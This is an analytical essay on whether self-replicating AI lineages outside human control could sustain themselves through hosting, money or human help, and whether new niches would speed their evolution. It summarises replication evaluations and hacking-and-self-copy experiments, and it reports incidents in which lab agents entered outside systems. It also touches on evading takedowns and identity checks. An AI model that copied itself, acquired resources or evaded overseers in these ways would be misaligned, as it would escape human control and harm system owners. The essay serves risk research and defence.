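The archive also removes much of the risk of entering a niche. A coding agent that solves few problems can stay in the archive indefinitely without using any computing power, and the search may return to it many rounds later. The first citrate users in the LTEE, by contrast, had to survive competition in every daily cycle while they still used citrate poorly. A lineage of AI copies outside human control would also have no archive to preserve its failures and no researcher to fund its next attempt.

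## Hosting, money and human attention as niches for self-replicating AI

A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI copies that runs and reproduces outside human control and passes on its changes. A niche for such a lineage would be a lasting source of computing, income or human help that lets new copies replace the ones that disappear. A stolen payment card might pay for a week of server time, but that wouldn't be enough to sustain a lineage.

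Self-replicating AI needs computers to run on, and money and human help matter mainly as ways to get them. The three resources are therefore not alternatives to one another, unlike glucose and citrate for *E. coli*. A lineage that rents servers needs money, whereas one that hijacks other people's devices could do without it.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give two conditions for agents, programs that act through a language model, to sustain themselves. An agent funds itself if its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost:

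E[R] ≥ C

C includes the cost of running the language model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A lineage persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The persistence condition concerns averages, so a small lineage can meet it and still die out. Suppose copies reproduce and disappear independently, and spawning is 20% faster than takedown. A lineage that starts with one copy then dies out with probability λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn, or about 83%. If it starts with ten copies, the risk falls to about 16%. Real takedowns would often remove many copies at once, such as when a company closes an account they share, so the true risk would be higher.

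### Testing the parts of replication

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a threat model for "rogue replication". AI companies were already familiar with the idea. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a tracked capability that required safeguards.

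*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities an agent would need: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), installing itself on new machines, acquiring money or computing, and keeping its access without coming back under human control. The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9.

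In those scores, a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. An agent that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but outside a test they could alert a bank or a hosting company.

Performance has risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

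A real agent would need to complete several steps in a row without detection. With four steps that each work 60% of the time, it would succeed about 13% of the time. The institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. Newer tests run the steps in sequence, but mostly in simplified environments.

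### Hosting

Hosting supplies the processors and memory that a copy runs on. How much a copy needs depends on what it takes with it.

Some agents can reproduce by copying a few text files. OpenClaw, for example, is free software that lets a language model act on a computer for long periods, and about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one agent from another. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *personality self replicators*, argues that current models are well able to copy such an agent to another server. The copy can run on a cheap server because the language model stays on its provider's computers. But the agent stops working if that provider refuses its requests and it can't find another provider.

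An agent that carries its own model does not depend on a provider, but it needs far better hardware. According to the post, the weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, roughly a million times the size of an agent's text files even if these have grown to a megabyte.

Other users already occupy both kinds of hosting. Paying customers rent servers, and many deliberately run agents on them. Criminals control much of the supply of badly protected devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes how criminals combine television boxes, appliances and security cameras into botnets, networks of hijacked devices that send spam or flood websites with traffic. A rogue lineage would enter a niche with established competitors, though nobody has measured how well botnets keep others out.

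Hosting companies could close the rented part of the niche by shutting down suspicious servers, and model providers could block the agents' requests. According to the post, only the most capable models could run long-lived agents in early 2026, so a few providers had great influence. That influence weakens as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become more capable.

Hijacked devices are harder to clear. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malicious program Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again. Removing an occupant does not close its niche. In the LTEE population Ara-3, for example, the bacteria that did not use citrate went extinct, but they could still re-establish themselves when added to later samples of the population.

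### What the copying tests found

The security research group Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a computer, install a working copy of themselves and have that copy continue the process. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

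The targets had weak defences, and Palisade told the agents which machines to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every step would be easy to notice.

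Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates the results to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, the number of copies started by Anthropic's model Opus reached 13,000 within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The simulator assumes an empty niche that never fills up, whereas any real network has a limited number of targets.

The projection has another weakness. Models such as Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen on the target machine instead. In a real chain of this kind, Qwen would do the next round of copying, at Qwen's success rate. The test also left out the inheritance that evolution requires, because the "offspring" of Opus ran Qwen rather than Opus.

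In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers built a program that reached 27 machines in a test network over five generations. If every generation had reproduced at the same rate, each copy would have produced about 1.6 new ones. Removing about four in ten copies before they reproduced would have brought that below one, and the lineage would have shrunk. The researchers also gave the program specialised tools for installing itself, because even leading models often fail at this step. With the tools, it installed a copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into.

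In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments with smaller models. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole replication process. According to The Korea Times, the model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

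The company also combined cheap devices to run a model that might be too demanding for one device. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes one such test, which used 15 television boxes and a small Google model. Parts of the copying process could take days on such hardware, but slow copying alone does not close the niche. If a device stays infected for a month and its copy takes three days to infect another, the lineage can grow as long as it keeps finding new devices. The lineage cannot grow if owners reset their devices every two days, because each copy is then erased before it can infect another device.

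Anthropic projected that smaller models could become able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, while the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li found the results worrying even though they came from controlled conditions. The projection covers only what models could do, and the experiments did not test whether copies would find enough unprotected machines and keep them.

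### Money

Money lets a lineage rent hosting and pay for a language model instead of stealing access to them. People and companies already compete for nearly every source of money, and many now use agents themselves. A rogue copy's main advantage would be that it could work for much less than a person. It would not have this advantage over an agent with a human sponsor, who can cover the agent's losses while it improves.

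Holding money is one of the easier steps for a self-replicating AI. Anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can control it without verifying their identity, and the models tested in RepliBench handled cryptocurrency transactions well. In 2025, however, they all failed the evaluation that required passing a bank-style identity check. The UK AI Security Institute expected better image generation to improve that result substantially, so identity checks may be a weaker barrier now.

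Earning enough to support themselves is harder for agents. Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents can do this for long in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. The test covers fields such as 3D modelling and architecture, but an agent looking for income could choose easier work.

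One such agent reportedly wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or less than 10 cents per post. Qu and colleagues also mention a model that its makers say costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous running would cost $168, which would leave an agent earning $200 a week about $32 for servers, tools, fees and failed attempts. The income and running cost come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent broke even, but they suggest that the margin could be thin.

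A week's profit from blogging would not show that a self-replicating AI had found a niche, because blog platforms can change their payment rules and advertising income depends on how many readers each post attracts. If a hundred copies of the AI published the same kind of post, they would compete for the same readers. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together, so researchers cannot yet say how close agents are to supporting themselves.

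Most documented cases of agents with money are human-run projects. The post on text-file agents describes attempts to fund agents through prediction markets, short-term jobs, new cryptocurrency tokens and ordinary job applications. Many failed, and some apparently succeeded. The post warns that success is hard to tell from hype because some of the people reporting it also sell guides to making money with agents.

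The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect agents to financial tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transfers and trades instead of only reading data. The institute did not check whether the interfaces worked as advertised. Being able to move its owner's money also does not give an agent an income of its own.

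Self-funding agents may also start out as businesses with human owners. Qu and colleagues describe several ways to divide the income. A developer who shares one wallet with all the copies takes the profit and can withdraw the money and stop them, but loses both the profit and that control if each copy keeps its own earnings. This gives developers a reason to prefer the shared wallet. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangement, or one in which copies pay the developer a share of their income, to appear before fully independent agents.

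Financial companies could close much of the money niche by tightening identity checks and freezing accounts. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, because agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. If an agent runs on only one host, that host can switch it off however rich the agent is. Money therefore supports a lineage only if the lineage can use it to run on several independent hosts.

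### Human attention and help

People can give an agent money, let it use their accounts, restart it after a shutdown or pass its prompts to others. This help could make up for skills the agent lacks. For example, an agent that cannot pass an identity check might find someone to open an account for it.

Many people already form some attachment to AI. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, the UK AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The institute also studied an online forum for users of a companion chatbot, where posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average during one outage and many users described something like withdrawal. People who miss a chatbot this much might help keep one running, though the institute did not test this.

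Commercial chatbots occupy most of this niche now. They run on more computing power than a rogue copy could easily obtain, which should make them better companions. But the institute found that small open-source models trained specifically to persuade can rival much larger ones, so a lineage might not need a leading model to compete for attention. In RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, though this is at best a rough guide to how real people would respond.

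Self-replicating agents also receive some direct support. According to the post on text-file agents, the creator of the project Automaton wants to build such agents and release them. The project is human-run, and the evidence shows what its creator hopes for, not that any agent has survived without him. The post also mentions a service that promised agents hosting beyond any central control, but describes it as probably a cryptocurrency scam.

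An AI agent's popularity is hard to interpret because it may be due to a person behind the account. In early 2026, Moltbook attracted wide interest as a supposed social network for agents. Some posts may have been close to spontaneous, but people had heavily prompted or faked others, and outsiders could rarely tell the difference.

Writers have also discussed chatbot personas that spread much as chain letters do, when users pass them on. A persona may influence what its users do, but each new copy depends on someone's decision to make it, so *personality self replicators* treats these personas as a separate phenomenon. They come closest to a lineage living on human attention, but they do not meet the definition of a rogue AI lineage as long as people control whether they run and reproduce.

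No single organisation can eliminate the social niche, because the people who help self-replicating AI may be scattered and act for different reasons. Hosts and model providers can still remove the copies these people keep running. Helpers also lose interest, and a lineage that depends on a few enthusiasts could end when they stop helping.

### No documented population so far

As of December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining, varying population of AI agents outside human control. The documented cases are controlled tests, human-run projects and incidents in which agents got further than their developers intended.

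In some of the 2026 incidents, which The Indian Express calls a "spate", laboratories' own agents got into outside systems. The incidents show that an agent can sometimes enter a system where a copy might run, but not that a lineage reproduced there or that selection favoured some copies over others. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters in October that the incidents made it sensible to consider whether AI could spread on its own, but that nobody yet knew how likely this was.

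A group of copies could keep itself running without evolving. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, points out that evidence of Darwinian evolution would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Suppose investigators found 900 copies of one variant and 100 of another. The common variant might be better at keeping its hosts, or it might have happened to reach a large network early. To tell which, investigators would need to know which copy produced which, what each one inherited, and how the variants fared from similar starting points.

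The published copying tests mainly measured how often copying worked, not whether changes in some copies helped those copies leave more descendants. Identical copies can fill a niche without adapting to it, so even a successful worm would not show whether new niches renew adaptation in AI lineages.

A small lineage could also exist unnoticed. A text-file agent that causes no obvious harm looks like any other program running on a rented server and sending requests to a language model. The lack of documented cases is therefore better evidence against a large, fast-growing population than against a few inconspicuous copies. Anthropic expects slow replicators to come before more aggressive ones that can break into better-protected machines. If so, the first evidence might come from a hosting company or model provider that traces a set of unexplained accounts to a common ancestor.

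## Whether new niches would renew adaptation in rogue AI lineages

No population of rogue AIs has been documented, so researchers can only argue from principles and analogies about how a rogue lineage would evolve. They have mostly debated whether natural selection would act on AI and whether it would make AI systems selfish. Many of the same arguments apply to the narrower question of whether a new niche would restart adaptation that had slowed.

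### The argument for renewal

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions do not mention genes or cells, and Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all of them.

He writes mainly about agents that companies and armed forces deploy, but parts of his argument also apply to lineages that nobody controls. He expects agents to specialise, because different tasks reward different abilities, and to change quickly, because software can edit its own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, which links the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation in a population.

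That theorem provides perhaps the best argument for renewal. Adaptation depends on heritable variation in fitness, which a new niche can increase before any new mutation arises. Suppose the copies in a lineage differ in how persuasively they write. While they all run on hijacked devices, this difference does not affect which copies survive. Once some of them depend on donations, the more persuasive ones spread faster, so selection can act on the existing difference.

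In a 2026 abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. A rogue lineage would evolve in an ecosystem scenario. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could inherit traits that its predecessors acquired during use, and improve by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations. A lineage that entered a new niche might therefore find the large improvements there much sooner than a bacterium would.

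The three researchers also argue that any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI selects for the ability to get around it, much as antibiotics select for resistance. This supports renewal less than it seems to, because if defenders keep changing the old niche, a lineage may keep adapting there without slowing down, and a new niche would have nothing to restart.

### The argument against

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can meet them and still differ greatly from what happens in the wild. They think AI development resembles breeding, in which people have made many dogs docile by choosing which ones reproduce. Companies, customers and regulators choose which AI systems to copy, and so far they have mostly wanted obedient ones. Even fierce competition need not change this. Airlines compete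 hard, and flying has become safer because passengers care about safety.

None of this prevents renewed adaptation in a lineage that has already escaped. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without supervision, or "went feral", could become dangerous. Their main argument is about how likely such lineages are to arise.

Some of their other points do apply to rogue AI. AI systems can take improvements from unrelated systems, which blurs the lines of descent, and they can change in large leaps. An agent that understands its own situation might also plan its evolution, in which case blind selection would matter less. But planning would not rule out renewed adaptation, because a lineage that worked out how to earn money would gain fitness in the financial niche, just as one that found a method by chance would.

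The exchange continued in 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, so many users shape which versions spread, which is more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many users is still breeding, just as countless farmers with different preferences bred the crop varieties of the Middle Ages. He also denies that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-modifying coding agents, comes close to an ecosystem, because people still set the benchmarks that decide which agents reproduce. Quillette published a shorter version of his case as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

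Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They say that this opens a route to evolution but is not yet a result of it. They also say that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

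The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Boudry finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or malice. They disagree about how soon that could happen. Whether adaptation would then speed up in new niches depends on questions that neither side has settled.

### What a copy inherits

A lineage can adapt only if its copies differ in ways that affect survival and pass those differences on. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) groups the risks of self-changing agents by the part that changes: the underlying model, the memory or the tools. In a rogue lineage, some of these parts would pass to a copy much more easily than others.

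Instructions, notes and small tools are text, so an agent can change them with very little computing power and pass on exact copies. If one copy learns which hosting company asks few questions and writes that down, all its descendants inherit the note. Retraining a model's weights can produce deeper changes, but it takes far more computing power than editing a file, and an agent can pass on the new weights only if it holds its own model. When an agent rents its model from a provider, an update by the provider changes every customer's agent at once, including those that defenders use.

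Copying errors would contribute very little variation. An agent made of 50 kilobytes of text has about 400,000 bits. If one bit in a trillion were copied wrongly, only one copy in 2.5 million would contain an error. That error rate is invented, but it is generous for a system that checks its files. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as reproducers without a source of variation. A rogue program of that kind could fill a niche without adapting to it. Useful variation would have to come from what agents learn or deliberately change.

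The closest biological comparison is the long wait before E. coli evolved growth on citrate in the LTEE. An agent can look for a new source of income on purpose, so a lineage would probably wait less time than this comparison suggests. But language models tend to return to the same few ideas when they modify programs repeatedly, and a lineage whose changes all come from one model may miss the same options that the model misses.

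Deliberate change can also serve a mistaken objective. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) mathematically compares Darwinian evolution with the inheritance of acquired traits and with evolution that agents direct themselves. It warns that more powerful systems may more quickly reach whatever behaviour a mistaken objective favours, without correcting the mistake. For example, an agent that keeps any change that raises this week's income might adopt a trick that earns well for a month and then gets all its accounts frozen. During that month it would be improving steadily by its own test while its chance of survival fell. Such errors seem most likely in a niche the lineage has just entered, where it has the least experience of what leads to a shutdown.

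### Whether specialists would form

The ecotypes in the LTEE population Ara-2 persist because doing better in one niche means doing worse in the other. A general-purpose model may face no comparable tradeoff. An agent can switch from renting servers to writing advertisements with the same weights and only a change of instructions. One type of agent could then occupy every niche.

That would prevent an adaptive radiation but not renewed adaptation. Just as an LTEE population can get better at using acetate without splitting, a generalist AI lineage might begin to improve quickly at earning money while continuing to rent servers.

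Some trade-offs look hard to avoid. A model that needs a terabyte of memory will not fit on a hijacked television box, and one small enough to fit will do worse at paid work. An agent must be visible to earn money and attract supporters, but must go unnoticed to survive on stolen hardware. Hendrycks compares specialised agents with an army of warriors, nurses and technicians, but this does not establish such a trade-off, because an army benefits from specialists who cooperate and rogue lineages might not cooperate.

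Unstable niches would favour generalists even where trade-offs exist. Suppose a generalist earns 80% as much as a specialist in either of two niches, and each niche is open half the time, independently of the other. The specialist averages 50% of its full income. The generalist can work whenever at least one niche is open, which is 75% of the time, so it averages 60% of the specialist's full income (0.8 × 0.75). If each niche is open 90% of the time, the specialist averages 90% and the generalist only about 79%. In this example, specialists do better only when their niche is open more than three quarters of the time. Defenders who keep closing niches may therefore prevent specialists from forming.

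The comparison with bacteria fails in one important respect. A cell that has lost a gene cannot easily recover it, whereas an agent can download a tool it has deleted. Specialisation in instructions and tools would therefore be easy to reverse, but changes to the weights, or to the kind of hardware a lineage can use, would be harder to undo, more like specialisation in bacteria.

### Whether sharing would merge the lineages

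Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages share their improvements freely. If every lineage soon copies whatever works, no lineage keeps an advantage for long. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, web browsers are an evolving population in which Internet Explorer lost out to Chrome. But Microsoft then copied its rival by replacing Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, and the two companies' browsers became more alike.

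The LTEE is not a good guide here, because its bacteria cannot exchange genes and lose many useful mutations to clonal interference. If rogue lineages could copy each other's discoveries, they would lose fewer of them and could adapt faster in both old and new niches. Many bacteria in nature do exchange genes, as Boudry and Friederich note, and still differ in how they live.

Sharing improvements might even help ecotypes last. General improvements eliminated ecotypes in the model by Good, Martis and Hallatschek, but if two AI lineages copied such improvements from each other, neither would fall behind the other. They could still differ in what each does best. For example, a method for passing identity checks is valuable to an agent with a bank account but useless to one that runs on security cameras.

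Sharing would change what a lineage's success means. If a script for renting servers spreads through unrelated agents, selection is acting on the script as much as on the agents. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and then stop, with no lasting unit holding them together. In such a population, investigators might find it easier to follow individual files than lines of descent.

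It is unknown how much rogue lineages would share with each other. A lineage gains nothing from helping its competitors, but it may be unable to stop them from copying code it leaves on other people's machines.

### Whether the niches are open

A new niche can renew a lineage's adaptation only if the lineage can get into it. In still broth, a wrinkly type already at the surface kept later lineages out. People, companies, criminals and authorised AI agents likewise already occupy the niches that a rogue lineage could use.

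Boudry emphasizes that a feral AI would have to compete with domesticated ones, some of which defenders would use to hunt it. He thinks computer viruses are the best precedent. A new virus may have a brief advantage because nobody recognises it yet, but defenders have always caught up long before it infected every computer.

That record is better evidence about whether rogue lineages would take over than about how fast they would adapt, because a lineage can adapt quickly while it is losing. And human programmers write most viruses and their improvements, so the history of viruses does not show what a program that varied by itself could do.

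In an invented example, ten thousand copies of an agent each make one new copy a week, and defenders then remove 90% of the total. Ten of the original copies have a change that makes them harder to find, so defenders remove only half of those and their offspring. The ordinary copies shrink to a fifth of their number every week, and about three are left after five weeks, while the evasive copies still number about ten. The evasive type has gone from 0.1% of the population to roughly three quarters, which is extremely fast adaptation, but only about 13 copies remain, and a little bad luck could wipe them out.

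Boudry's remark about new viruses also suggests how defenders could create niches. If they concentrate on the most common methods, rare methods are safer. This is negative frequency dependence, and it would favour a variety of small lineages that each used an unusual method. These niches would be narrow, because a method that spread would attract defenders' attention and lose its protection.

The biological comparison understates the power of defenders in one way, because a payment company can end a whole way of earning money by changing its rules, whereas a mat of bacteria can fill the surface of a flask but cannot remove it. The comparison overstates their power in another way, because the flask has a fixed size, while demand for cheap online work may grow and leave room for newcomers beside the established workers.

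### Whether old skills would help

Whether adaptation speeds up again also depends on how much of what a lineage has learned carries over to the new niche. If too little carries over, the lineage may fail before it can improve. If everything carries over, its fitness jumps on entry but then rises as slowly as before, because it has little left to gain. Renewed adaptation should be most likely between these extremes, where the lineage can survive but still has much to learn.

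Adaptation left *P. fluorescens* less able to enter new niches, but it helped prepare an LTEE lineage to use citrate. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes another case in which earlier adaptation helped. Researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein and then selected for a different colour. Proteins that had evolved under strong selection folded more reliably and tolerated mutations better, which let them reach the new colour faster.

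A rogue AI lineage could similarly gain an advantage in any niche if it became better at testing its own changes. Some coding agents evolved procedures for modifying themselves that also sped up improvement on an unfamiliar task. By contrast, a list of poorly protected servers would not help a lineage earn money.

The lineage would also bring traits from before its escape. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs keep much of what breeders gave them and are still more likely to lick people than bite them. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable. Those traits might help a lineage that depends on human attention or paid work but be of little use to one that hides on stolen hardware. The first gains after escape might therefore come more easily in some niches than in others.

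Bacteria are probably the poorest guide to how much a rogue AI could improve after entering a new niche. *Instrumental succession* warns against assuming that AI systems, which are engineered, will behave like organisms, which evolved. The LTEE ancestor was new to its flask, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about finance, computer security and persuasion. It might therefore start close to the best that its weights allow, and later edits to its instructions might add only small gains, not the large ones that renewed adaptation depends on.

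### An illustration: from hosting to finance

The formula for the speed of adaptation, v ≈ 2NUs², shows what a move between niches would require. Here N is the number of copies, U is the chance that a new copy carries a new, heritable and useful change, and s is the reproductive advantage of such a change. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

A hypothetical lineage of 10,000 AI copies runs on rented servers. It has already made its big improvements, and new ones add only 1%. Then 500 of the copies start supporting themselves through financial work.

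| Situation | N | U | s | Speed compared with hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting, before the move | 10,000 | u | 1% | 1 |
| Finance, large gains | 500 | u | 5% | 1.25 |
| Finance, moderate gains | 500 | u | 3% | 0.45 |
| Finance, large gains but half as many useful changes | 500 | u ÷ 2 | 5% | about 0.63 |

Only one of the three financial cases counts as renewed adaptation. Because the number of copies fell to a twentieth, the gains had to rise by a factor of more than √20, or about 4.5, to keep the old pace. The speeds in the table are also per generation. If a financial copy needs four days to open accounts and reproduce, while a hosting copy needs one, even the best financial case adapts less than a third as fast per day as the hosting copies.

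Nobody knows any of these quantities for a rogue lineage. There is no population in which to count N. U depends on how agents change themselves and on what copies inherit. Measuring s would require competitions between copies, and nobody has run any. The time between generations would depend on the defenders as well as the agents.

The formula may not apply either. For a lineage of 10,000 copies, it holds only if far fewer than one new copy in 92,000 carries a useful change. Agents that deliberately improve themselves could easily exceed that rate. Many changes would then spread at the same time, and the outcome would depend on whether lineages could combine them. The formula also omits takedowns that remove many copies at once.

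### What to measure

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to decide when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes evaluating self-improving systems over whole lineages as well as at single moments. Neither proposal would by itself show whether new niches renew adaptation, but an experiment on a closed network could.

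Researchers would let agents reproduce in a simulated hosting market until their gains had nearly levelled off, saving copies along the way. They would then give some populations access to a simulated financial market and keep matched populations out. All populations would have the same model, number of copies and computing power. At regular intervals, agents would compete with their own recent ancestors in the niche they occupied.

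| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Entrants improve faster than they did before entry, and faster than the copies kept out | Open niches renew adaptation |
| Agents saved late in the experiment do worse in an empty financial market than agents saved early | Adapted lineages lose the ability to enter new niches |
| Entrants thrive in an empty market but fail where other agents already work | Niches fill up |
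| Copies kept out improve about as fast as entrants | Adaptation continues without a new niche |

More than one of these results could occur. A lineage might improve quickly in a market with no competitors but be unable to enter one where competitors are established, in which case renewal would happen, but rarely.

Further versions of the experiment could test the disputed points. Researchers could move a successful agent's memory files into an unrelated agent and see whether that agent also spread faster, which would help show what copies inherit. Returning financial specialists to the hosting market would show whether they had lost old skills while gaining new ones. Researchers could also run populations with and without the ability to copy each other's files, and against defenders that either stayed the same or adapted. If adaptation among the copies kept out of the new niche slowed only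 when the defenders stayed the same, the arms race was sustaining it.

Entrants that earn money in a new niche could buy more servers and run more copies of themselves, and the larger population could produce more useful changes. Researchers could see how much of any acceleration came from this growth by limiting the number of copies in some populations and lifting the limit in others.

The number of populations needed depends on how much they vary. If rates of improvement typically differed by 30% between identical populations, about seven of each kind would usually be enough to detect an acceleration of 50%. Detecting an acceleration of 20% would take about 36 of each. Running that many populations would be expensive with large models but feasible with small ones, although small models may differ from large ones in the abilities that matter.

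A simulated market would contain only the opportunities its designers thought of. If a real rogue lineage ever appeared, investigators could learn more from niches that closed in some places and stayed open in others. For example, a payment company might block suspected agents in one country a month before blocking them elsewhere. Hosting companies and model providers could then trace related copies in both places and compare how quickly new variants replaced old ones before and after the block. If access to money had been renewing adaptation, improvement should slow first in the country with the earlier block, even among copies that still had enough servers.
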